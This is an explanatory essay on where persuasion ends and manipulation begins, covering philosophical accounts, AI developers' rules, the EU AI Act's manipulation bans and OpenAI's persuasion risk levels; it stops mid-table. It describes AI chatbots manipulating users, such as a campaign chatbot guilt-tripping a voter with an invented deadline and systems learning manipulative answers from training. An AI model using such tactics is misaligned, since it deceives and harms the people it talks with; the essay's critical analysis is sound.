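# Persuasion, manipulation and honest argument: where the line falls and how it is measured

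## What persuasion is and what it is compared with

Persuasion is the deliberate use of communication to influence what other people believe, feel or do, while leaving them free to refuse. Parents, advertisers, lawyers, doctors and election campaigns all do it. Aristotle wrote about how it works nearly 2,400 years ago, Quintilian opened a school in Rome to teach it, and social scientists have since run thousands of experiments on it. Chatbots (programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language) and social media feeds now change minds too, on a larger scale than any orator did. They raise the same old question of which ways of changing a mind are fair to the person whose mind changes.

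### O'Keefe's definition

A standard starting point is the work of the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which Worthington explains in *What is Persuasion?*. O'Keefe looked for what the uncontroversial cases of persuasion have in common and found five features. First, the attempt succeeds, which is why "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense. Second, the persuader intends the result, which is why accidental persuasion needs the word "accidentally". Third, the other person has some freedom, so stealing a roommate's textbook is not persuading her to lend it. Fourth, the persuader uses communication, so pushing someone down the stairs to get her to clean up a mess at the bottom is not persuasion. Fifth, the other person's mind changes, even when the persuader mainly wants to change what she does.

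Defining persuasion as successful makes it awkward to study, since the data include failed attempts. The textbook chapter *Persuasion* counts these as persuasion because the intention is present whatever the outcome. The choice matters little as long as writers say "attempted persuasion" when they mean an attempt. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adds a more useful refinement: the persuader wants attitudes to move in a particular direction, and an attempt that moves them the other way has failed.

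The freedom condition is harder to interpret. McKenna reads it as excluding manipulation and indoctrination as well as coercion, because all three circumvent the target's freedom. On that reading, "manipulative persuasion" is close to a contradiction. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, uses "persuasion" even more narrowly, to mean offering reasons in order to change someone's mind on a moral matter. On the broader reading, flattery or a guilt trip counts as persuasion as long as the person could have said no. The advantage of this reading is that it leaves open whether some persuasion is harmful, instead of settling the question by definition.

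### Honest argument and its neighbours

Honest argument is the open presentation of evidence and reasons that the speaker takes to be sound, and that the listener can inspect and reject. Philosophers usually call it rational persuasion. McKenna borrows a definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas with four conditions:

1. A brings it about that B adopts some attitude.
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for it.
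3. B adopts the attitude because B recognises at least some of those reasons.
4. A intends all of this.

Suppose you argue for higher taxes, and your friend does her own research and comes to agree because of what she finds. You have changed her mind, but the third condition fails. As worded, the conditions do not require A to believe the reasons, but honest argument does. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) reports that the usual view in medical ethics also includes this requirement, treating influence by argument as ethically unproblematic provided the influencer thinks the reasons are true.

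Reasons don't have to be stated as premises. McKenna's example is a video of a factory farm with almost no narration. The video seems to give viewers reasons to think factory farming is wrong without stating any, and a viewer who changes her mind may be responding rationally. So one can doubt that the film-maker is engaged in rational persuasion and still think the viewer has reasoned well.

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or corrupting the target's judgement. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, with some stressing hidden influence and others trickery or pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a standard example. Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. When his reasons fail to persuade her, he makes her feel guilty for preferring Y. The entry lists nine more of Irving's options, including nagging,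 exaggeration and playing up a fear. It adds that the details matter, since making Tonya feel guilty about Y may not be manipulation if Y is seriously immoral.

Deception causes a false belief. A liar does this by asserting something false, but a seller who winds back a car's odometer deceives the buyer without saying anything. Deception and manipulation overlap, but some manipulation, such as nagging, involves no falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) entry on lying and deception surveys disputes about what counts as deception, including whether it requires giving someone a false belief or whether preventing her from acquiring a true one is enough. The answer can affect whether deliberately leaving something out counts as deception.

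Coercion is force or the threat of it, as when a gang threatens to beat anyone who votes no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling from the term by stipulation. Threats short of violence are harder to classify, and Worthington treats "lend me your textbook or I'll evict you" as a borderline case of persuasion. Part of the difficulty is that people who give in to a threat do, in a sense, choose, and Hobbes thought that a promise made out of fear could still bind. Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, offer a helpful test, which is whether the influence achieves "private acceptance". The frightened voter complies, but nothing has led her to think that yes is the right answer.

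Incentives mostly fail the same test. If a professor offers extra credit for attending a lecture, a student may go for the credit while still thinking the lecture a waste of an evening. An influential scheme in medical ethics, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, classes such offers as manipulation because it uses that term for everything between rational persuasion and coercion. Blumenthal-Barby reasonably objects that hardly anyone would say the professor was manipulating the student. She adds that an offer can fit two categories at once, since money for joining a weight-loss programme is a consideration to weigh and also works by exciting a desire.

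A nudge is a deliberate, non-coercive change to the setting in which people choose. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in the pension scheme automatically and let them opt out. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that such a default is an implicit recommendation, and so gives anyone who trusts the employer a reason to stay enrolled. McKenna accepts this for pensions, but holds that the picture of a fly in some urinals, put there to improve men's aim, offers no reason.

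Defenders of nudging often point out that options have to be arranged somehow, since a cafeteria must put some food at eye level. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation responds with an analogy to a packed subway train. Passengers will bump into each other whatever a man on the train does, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

### Ranked feeds

A ranked feed is a stream of posts or clips that a program puts in order for each user. In an engagement-optimised feed, a model predicts which items will produce the most recorded activity, such as clicks, replies, likes and viewing time, and the program orders them accordingly. Individual clips may well persuade, since their makers often intend to convince viewers of something. The ordering is harder to classify. O'Keefe's features require someone who intends to change the viewer's mind, and the company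 running the feed may want only more viewing time. McKenna's condition of direction also fails if the company does not care which way opinion moves. The chapter *Persuasion* describes a comparable case, in which a student notices someone asleep in a lounge and decides to take a nap. The sleeper has influenced the student without persuading them. A feed that shifts opinion as a by-product seems similar, except that a company built it, can study its effects and can change it.

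UXmatters' *Persuasion and Manipulation* (2008) quotes B. J. Fogg, who wrote about persuasive technology, as defining persuasion more loosely, as an attempt to change "attitudes or behaviors or both", with no restriction on the means. By this definition, a feed can persuade people to keep watching, though not necessarily persuade them *of* anything. A feed may still be harmful even if it has no message. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite studies in which AI products optimised for engagement, including some companion chatbots, unintentionally reinforced harmful beliefs. They also say that the role of systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms, needs more research.

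### Three senses of "symmetric"

Arguments about fair persuasion often turn on whether it is "symmetric", and people use the word for three different things.

The main sense of symmetry concerns truth. Persuasion is truth-symmetric if it succeeds as often for false claims as for true ones, and truth-asymmetric if it succeeds more often for true claims. Flattery is probably truth-symmetric, because a listener who has warmed to the speaker may accept a bad cost estimate as easily as a good one. Inviting her to check the estimate against a published budget should favour the good one, at least if she does check.

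Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows what is at stake. When you learn that a technique has won someone over, the odds that the claim is true change by this factor:

(success rate for true claims) ÷ (success rate for false claims)

If a hypothetical technique persuades 30 in 100 listeners whether or not the claim is true, its success leaves the odds that the claim is true unchanged. If it persuades 30 in 100 when the claim is true and 10 in 100 when it is false, its success triples those odds. Bengio and colleagues identify a gap in the evidence on whether AI systems are equally able to induce true and false beliefs.

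Two-sided persuasion is symmetric between opponents, who have the same tools and the same audience. If both campaigns in a referendum rent the same chatbot, neither gains an advantage from it, and Bengio and colleagues note that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the effect of any one source. But the chatbot may also be truth-symmetric, meaning that it argues as effectively for false claims as for true ones, in which case an even contest does little to help voters find out who is right. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, writes that the democratic ideal of people changing their views in response to the better argument works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. A two-sided contest presents voters with competing positions but does not guarantee that the information about them is reliable.

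In mutual persuasion, each party tries to persuade and is open to being persuaded. *Mutual Persuasion* (Dari-Mattiacci and Grossi, 2018) calls this the symmetric setting, in contrast to the usual economic model, in which one sender tries to persuade one receiver. In the paper's model, two people lean towards different options, and each holds some private evidence. Neither can lie, but either can withhold part of their evidence so that the other may misread it.

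In an illustrative case, two neighbours are about to vote on a rail line, and each has evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. One leans so strongly towards yes that she will vote for it if she thinks it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being the right choice. Her own evidence points to no, which puts that chance at 30 per cent, so she still plans to vote yes. If her neighbour candidly shares evidence that also points to no, her estimate drops to about 16 per cent and she switches. But he leans towards no, and she knows that when his evidence favours yes, he might make it look as if it favours no. By the model's formula, his evidence changes her vote only if he would do this in at most about one in five such cases. If he would do it more often, she discounts his evidence enough that she still votes yes. In the model, it is also possible for both people to end the conversation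 with their opinions reversed.

### Four cases

The rail line is a convenient test for the proposals that follow. A voter is undecided on a ballot measure to build it, and she might meet any of these:

- Case A: a chatbot sets out the evidence on both sides.
- Case B: an advocate for the line gives her only points in favour, all of them true.
- Case C: a chatbot working for the yes campaign makes her feel guilty for hesitating and tells her she must decide tonight, when the vote is a week away.
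- Case D: a feed shows her clip after clip about the measure because they keep her watching.

She might vote yes in all four cases, so we can't tell them apart by her vote alone. The definitions only partly separate the cases. If the chatbot in Case A isn't promoting a side, then on McKenna's account it informs her without persuading her. Case B clearly fits O'Keefe's definition, but Blumenthal-Barby puts influence by omission in its own category, separate from reason and argument. Case C combines a guilt trip with deception about the deadline. In Case D, it is not clear that anyone is trying to change her mind about trains.

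Three proposals define where harmful persuasion begins. Under the first, persuasion is harmful when its method bypasses or corrupts the listener's judgement, whatever the outcome. Under the second, it is harmful when the changed belief or action does damage. Under the third, it is harmful when its method would have worked just as well if the claim had been false.

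## Drawing the line by method

Suppose the rail line is a good idea, and the chatbot in Case C leads the undecided voter to a true belief and the right vote by inventing a deadline and making her feel guilty for hesitating. If the method determines what counts as manipulation, the campaign has still wronged her. This is a process harm, a wrong in how someone influences a person, regardless of the outcome.

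### Why a good result may not be enough

The best support for this view comes from cases where manipulation helps its target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably forgive him. But it seems he should still have used an honest method if he had one, which is hard to explain if the only objection to manipulation is harm to Tonya.

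Philosophers would say that Irving's act is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against it even if something else outweighs it. If Irving is an interrogator and Tonya has hidden a bomb, manipulating her is justified, but it still counts against the act, so an equally effective honest method would be better. Some philosophers defend only a presumption against manipulation, which certain settings cancel, as when a player disguises a move in a game without wronging the opponent.

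*Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft by the philosopher Moti Gorin, may give the strongest account of what is wrong with the manipulator's method. Someone who is trying to persuade honestly will typically stop when she notices that her argument is unsound, even if the listener has missed the mistake, because she wants him to be convinced for the right reasons. A self-interested manipulator would carry on because he chose the argument for its effect, so if his target ends up with a true belief, that is partly luck.

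This doesn't quite cover Irving, who would presumably stop if he came to think Tonya would be better off going back. Gorin accepts that well-meaning manipulators respond to reasons this way. Massimo Renzo's explanation, which the encyclopedia reports, fits Irving better. Irving cares about Tonya's happiness, but he does not treat her as someone who is free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

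Not everyone accepts that the method matters in itself. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation, such as in courtship, is benign or even valuable. One reply is that a person with false information may keep her values and her ability to choose but be less able to get what she has chosen. Sophie Gibert makes a more fundamental objection, that manipulation is not wrong in itself and wrongful cases are wrong only because they infringe some other right. It is hard to find such a right for every wrongful case without inventing rights for the purpose. For example, it is not obvious what right a guilt trip infringes.

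### Five accounts of manipulation

If method matters, we still need to identify which methods are manipulative. Many philosophers start from the idea that manipulation *bypasses reason*. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, though such advertisements probably don't work. Taken this literally, the definition excludes nearly everything that people ordinarily call manipulation. None of Irving's tactics in the encyclopedia's original list, from guilt trips to nagging, stops Tonya from thinking. But a looser definition that covered any non-rational influence would include too much. Someone who dresses smartly for an interview gives the panel little evidence of what she is like from day to day, yet it would be odd to accuse her of manipulating them.

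*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as *hidden influence*, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In one of its opening examples, journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A teenager can see the advertisement, but not why it appeared at that moment. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a second paper by the same authors that year, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that the deeper harm is to their autonomy rather than their finances.

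Some manipulation is open, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. In an example from Gorin's draft, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of what he is up to. She relapses and loses the promotion. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) reports that Susser and colleagues would class open influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Neither label fits here, since the colleague makes no threat and hardly offers an argument. Requiring only that the manipulator's *intentions* be hidden does not help either, because a teenager who nags his parents for a phone has an obvious intention.

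Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) treats manipulation as trickery in a broad sense. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant. Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Iago does this in Shakespeare's *Othello* without needing an outright lie. He hints that Othello's wife is unfaithful, lets a misplaced handkerchief pass for evidence, and then exploits the resulting jealousy.

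In Noggle's account, the ideals that count are the manipulator's own. He models this on lying, where someone who asserts what he believes to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true. An advantage is that whether a technique is manipulative can depend on who uses it. A psychologist who uses conditioning to make a patient's desires match what the patient thinks best is providing therapy. But Noggle has to accept that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because the racist thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle would condemn him for his racism instead.

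Werner takes this further with the example of Egon, who believes that other people's thoughts and feelings are ideal whenever they serve him. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but he never leads them away from what he regards as their ideal condition, so by Noggle's definition he never manipulates them, which seems a serious problem. Replacing the manipulator's standard with an objective one would classify Egon as a manipulator, but also anyone who passes on a mistake in good faith.

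Pressure is a separate difficulty for Noggle. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife to eat her lunch or he will hurt himself. She may form no false belief, and her alarm may be fitting. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a similar case, in which a doctor makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but refusing is awkward. On this account, manipulation falls between argument and coercion because of how much pressure it applies.

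Pressure can't be a complete definition of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello by tricking him, without pressuring him. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. But if manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, what do the two have in common? According to the encyclopedia, Noggle's more recent answer is that both induce mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. It is doubtful that pressure always works like that, since Mark's wife may judge, correctly, that a bad lunch is the lesser evil.

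Klenk thinks the common factor is *carelessness*. Manipulators choose their method because it works, not because it helps the other person see reasons. Klenk's test is whether the speaker would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons to the listener. A speaker who wouldn't have is manipulating. To avoid manipulation, the chosen method must also be one that would in fact reveal reasons. Manipulation then resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that shows no regard for whether it is true. Since carelessness needs no plan, the account also covers people who sulk or charm their way to what they want without realising it.

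Klenk's test may be too broad. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster of a medicine's real benefits is not manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care about the readers' wider aims. But if the marketer would have used a catchy jingle had jingles sold more medicine, he fails the test, even though his poster is accurate and has the same wording as one a conscientious doctor might have put up. Klenk can reply that manipulation is not always wrong, and says as much about lovers and the parents of young children. That makes the account more plausible, but calling someone manipulative then no longer implies that they did anything wrong.

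### Gorin's election case

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin argues that manipulators can work through their target's reasoning. His first example is Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones quotes Scripture while promoting his policies, although he is very sceptical about God and the truth of Scripture. His listeners infer that he is like them and vote for him because, given their values, that is a reason to do so.

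Jones has not bypassed anyone's reason, since his plan would fail if his listeners couldn't draw the inference. So the literal version of the bypassing account is false, if we agree that he manipulates them. Its defenders can retreat to saying that he *subverts* their reasoning. Gorin tries several versions of this reply:

1. Subversion might mean producing a state of mind that interferes with thought, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a doctor can put a patient off a treatment by telling her that 10 per cent of patients die instead of that 90 per cent survive. He hasn't created the bias that he exploits.
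2. It might mean stopping people's reasoning from serving their own aims. But suppose Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism, and Jacques reflects on them and kills himself. His reasoning has worked properly, given what he believes and values.
3. It might mean steering people away from what they really have reason to do. This covers Jacques if his views about suicide were mistaken. But a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

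Gorin imagines a candidate called Green who cares only about global warming but knows she would lose if she centred her campaign on it. She finds out which other policies are popular and argues for them persuasively, whether or not she supports them. After she wins, she starts cutting emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones. Her supporters therefore voted for good reasons, but she still seems to have manipulated them.

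The other accounts apply to Jones fairly well. Noggle's definition easily covers him because he is trying to give his listeners a false belief about his faith. He also fails Klenk's test, since he would presumably have quoted something else if it had won more votes. The hidden-influence account covers him only if his insincerity counts as part of what is hidden, because everyone can hear the quotations and knows that he wants votes. The pressure account doesn't cover him, but that is a problem only if it is meant to cover all manipulation.

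Gorin thinks that Green is also a counterexample to Noggle, because she offers good reasons. This is less convincing, since Noggle counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation, and Green keeps quiet about the aim that drives her whole campaign. The same reply works for another of Gorin's cases, in which someone spends two months giving a friend sound advice so that the friend will later believe an enormous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. The adviser was trying to make his friend trust him when he himself thought such trust was a mistake. Both cases refute the idea that manipulation must damage the target's reasoning, but not the idea that it involves a trick, as long as the trick can concern the speaker's purposes.

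### When an appeal to emotion is legitimate

Few philosophers want to say that most moral persuasion is manipulative, as it would be if only unemotional argument were honest. Even asking people to imagine how they would feel in someone else's place would count as manipulation. Noggle's example of a legitimate appeal is a vivid description of starving children, meant to make the listener sad enough to take their suffering as seriously as it deserves. The description may work partly by non-rational means, but it helps the listener see the situation more accurately.

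An emotion can go wrong by not fitting the facts. In one of Noggle's cases, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when only disappointment is called for. An emotion can also fit facts that have no bearing on the decision. Jill has good reason to worry about losing her job, but Jack manipulates her if he brings it up while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping she will be too anxious to argue.

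By this rule, a campaigner for the rail line could fairly describe a fatal crash on the road it would relieve, if the line would make such crashes rarer and the description doesn't exaggerate how common they are. Using the same crash to win support for a new ticket hall would be manipulative. Klenk starts from a different point but reaches a similar position, because a display of emotion can help someone recognise reasons.

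The rule doesn't settle cases where people disagree about how much fear or anger a situation deserves, and Noggle doubts that there is an objective standard. The political theorist Keith Dowding would prohibit persuaders from appealing to emotions that they don't share. That would rule out cynical fear campaigns but not those run by sincere alarmists.

### Rules for AI systems

Several of these accounts depend on what the influencer believes or intends, which makes them awkward to apply to software. The encyclopedia's example is an algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps whichever get more people to vote for a certain candidate. It may well settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that this isn't manipulation. An attractive alternative is to ask whether the designers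 took enough care to prevent such influences, since that leaves somebody responsible.

There is also a more practical approach. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) do something like this in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which concerns systems that produce text, images or speech. They separate rational persuasion from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. They then list six mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion:

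- building trust and rapport, for example by flattering or agreeing with the user;
- anthropomorphism, meaning human-like features, such as talk of having feelings;
- personalisation, which uses what the system knows about the user;
- deception and lack of transparency;
- manipulative strategies, such as playing on guilt or fear;
- altering the choice environment, for example by changing how options appear.

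The list is useful because an investigator can look for most of these things in a transcript without first deciding whether a chatbot has intentions. But they are not all wrong in themselves, so the list is less useful for deciding where the line falls. A good maths tutor, for example, builds rapport and adapts to the student, and it would be strange to call this a process harm.

AI developers have written similar distinctions into their rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means. These include evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It also tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The condition on emotional appeals is close to Noggle's view of emotion,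 except that "accurate and relevant" sounds like an objective standard.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on whose purposes the influence serves. The assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. OpenAI allows its models to write general political persuasion, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. An advocate could therefore get help with a leaflet for the rail line, but not with a message built around one voter's anxieties.

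### The disclosure test

Anthropic's constitution also contains a rule of thumb. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or that it expects would upset them if they found out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. Gorin's draft contains a related principle, which he calls the Transparency Norm: people should not hide their intentions from someone when those intentions are relevant to that person's plans or interests.

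Gorin uses the example of Carlos to show what the norm adds to a ban on lying. Carlos has just had a poor performance review, and he tells his boss that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said it even if he thought the reorganisation was a disaster, because he only wants her to like him. He isn't lying, but he couldn't tell her why he was saying it without spoiling the effect.

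The test works well on most of the difficult cases so far. Jones can't tell his audience that he doubts all the Scripture he is quoting to win their votes, and Green can't announce that her platform serves some other purpose. The doctor who quotes the death rate would have to admit that he chose it to put his patient off. In each case the influence depends on the other person not knowing about it.

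The test does less well with pressure, which can be applied openly. The man who tempts his alcoholic colleague is open about it, as is the teenager who wants a phone, and Egon might happily explain his methods to anyone who asked. Anthropic's second question, about whether the person would be upset, helps with people who are shameless, but not much when the target already knows, is already upset, and gives in anyway. The test also produces some false alarms, since a friend planning a surprise party hides her intentions too. Gorin allows that the reach of his norm varies with context. So failing the test is a good reason to suspect manipulation, but passing it doesn't show that the influence is honest.

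### The voter in Cases A to C

Case C is the easiest to judge. The false deadline is a trick by any definition, and it would stop working as soon as the chatbot admitted that the vote was a week away. The guilt trip is harder to classify. It puts pressure on the voter, but it isn't hidden and it leaves her able to think, so it doesn't count as manipulation under the hidden-influence or bypassing accounts. Noggle would call it manipulative if the campaign staff who deployed the chatbot don't really believe that an undecided voter has anything to feel guilty about. These judgments don't depend on whether the rail line is a good idea, as defenders of the method view intend.

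Case A looks like honest argument on every account except Klenk's, and it fails his only if the developer offers both sides purely because balanced answers attract customers and would stop if they no longer did. Even then, it is hard to see how this wrongs the voter, who receives the same evidence either way. The developer's indifference is a weak objection to this conversation, though it is a reason to worry about how the developer will act later.

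In Case B, an advocate gives only true points in favour of the line. He puts no pressure on the voter, and if she knows that he is an advocate, he isn't hiding his purpose. For Noggle, whether he is manipulating her depends on why he left the other points out. He is giving sincere advice if he thinks they are irrelevant, but manipulating her if he thinks they would rightly change her mind. The leaflet could be the same in either case, so she couldn't tell from it whether she was being manipulated.

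## Drawing the line by effect

When an advocate leaves out the drawbacks of a rail line, we may need to know his private motives to say whether he has manipulated a voter. Judging persuasion by its effects on the voter or the public avoids that problem, because an outsider can at least investigate those effects.

This view has two versions. In the harm version, influence crosses the line when it damages people, for example by leading them to lose their savings or injure themselves. In the power version, any strong ability to move opinion is dangerous, however polite the method, because of who holds it and how many people it reaches. The European Union's AI Act includes a harm test. OpenAI added something close to the power version to its safety policy in 2023 and removed it in 2025.

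### The bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU, and the first two concern manipulation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. That month the European Commission explained how it interprets them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). It formally adopted the guidelines in July, according to BioDiritto's 2025 entry on them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

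Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
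4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition concerns method, so the ban does not depend on effect alone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first draft of the law covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed for a wider list. That change was sensible because very little real manipulation is subliminal. The Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. The techniques need not be hidden. The ban also applies when people notice the influence but cannot resist it, so it could cover a chatbot that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink.

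The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional either. A system may learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or because people rate manipulative answers more highly during training. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions against serious harm. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A chatbot's ordinary factual mistakes usually won't count as deceptive if the provider has warned users about them, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health and elections.

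The third condition comes largely from EU consumer law. Any successful argument leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so the condition separates manipulation from honest argument mainly by requiring that the technique impair the person's judgement. The Commission says that the impairment must be substantial. Regulators should normally consider the technique's effect on an average member of the target group, though they may look at particular individuals when a system tailors its messages to them. They need to prove only that the technique is likely to change people's behaviour, not that it already has. Truth is not a complete defence, because the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

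The harm in the fourth condition can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission suggests considering how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. A bruise would not normally be enough, but a heart attack would be. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water. The provider could break the law without intending harm if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and did too little to prevent it.

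Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because they are young or old, have a disability, or are in a specific social or economic situation. It bans AI systems that take advantage of this to distort their behaviour materially. The ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also doesn't require showing that the system impaired an informed decision because, as the Commission explains, these people may already be less able to make one. For example, the ban covers a system that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. Loneliness doesn't qualify as a specific social situation, since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

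### What counts as lawful persuasion

The Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which the ban does not cover. A lawful persuader is open about the system's purpose and how it works. The system may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives people relevant and accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it. Consent can matter too. A language-learning app could use subliminal techniques without manipulating anyone if its users understood and freely agreed to this.

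Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. But the Commission objects to a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive goods when they are most likely to buy. Obeying other laws, such as those on data protection, makes a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion but doesn't guarantee it.

Most of this is about method, but the Commission also claims that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. That definition of persuasion is too strict. A union negotiator may win a pay rise with honest evidence about wages elsewhere, at some cost to the employer, and it would be odd to say that she hadn't persuaded him. A conflict of interest is better treated as a reason to look closely at the method.

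### Manipulation that does no damage

A harm test permits manipulation that turns out well. The Commission accepts this in its example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users give up smoking. Users may feel some discomfort and stress, but the health benefits outweigh these, so the chatbot falls outside Article 5. The Commission adds that there is no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits. But if users haven't agreed to subliminal influence, promoting healthy habits this way seems to be the sort of hidden influence that defenders of the method view object to. As with Irving and Tonya, an equally effective honest method would have been better.

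One reply is that the Act marks where the heaviest penalties begin, not where wrongdoing begins. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly for that reason. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, without requiring significant harm. This reply is a good defence of the Act, but it doesn't help the harm version as an account of what makes persuasion wrong, because it implies that harmless manipulation can be wrong too.

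Defenders of the harm version could instead count the loss of free choice as a harm. The smoking chatbot would then have harmed its users even if they all quit smoking and were glad they did. But this would make every manipulative method harmful by definition, and the harm version would then seem to differ little from the method view.

A better reply is to judge by expected harm. A company that routinely manipulates its users will probably hurt some of them eventually, even if most conversations go well, and the words "reasonably likely" in Article 5 allow regulators to act before that happens. This test covers manipulators who avoid causing harm only by luck, but not a careful one who reliably leaves people better off.

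The harm version has the opposite problem with honest arguments that end badly. In Gorin's example, James gives his cousin Jacques the strongest arguments for atheism in order to drive him to suicide. If a friend had offered the same arguments sincerely, with no idea how Jacques would react, the outcome would be just as terrible, but it seems wrong to call the friend's argument harmful persuasion in the relevant sense. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act avoids this result only because it includes a condition about technique.

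Harm is an especially difficult test to use in politics. Opponents of the rail line may think a yes vote would waste billions, while supporters may think a no vote would lead to more deaths on the road. A regulator might have to decide who was right about the rail line before it could decide whether a campaign had harmed the voters it won over. It could enforce a rule against inventing deadlines without settling that question.

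### From individual harm to power

Article 5 is mainly about harm from distorted decisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models focuses more on large-scale harm. Companies following it assess their most advanced models for "systemic" risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary under the code. It defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

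An operation like that can be dangerous even if no individual voter loses money or becomes ill. But the definition still refers to manipulation and distortion, whereas the power version applies even to a campaign that treats each voter fairly.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came close to this position. The framework set out how the company would test its models for catastrophic risks, and persuasion was one of four categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI graded persuasive ability by comparing it with human persuasion:

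| Level | Persuasive strength | OpenAI's reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
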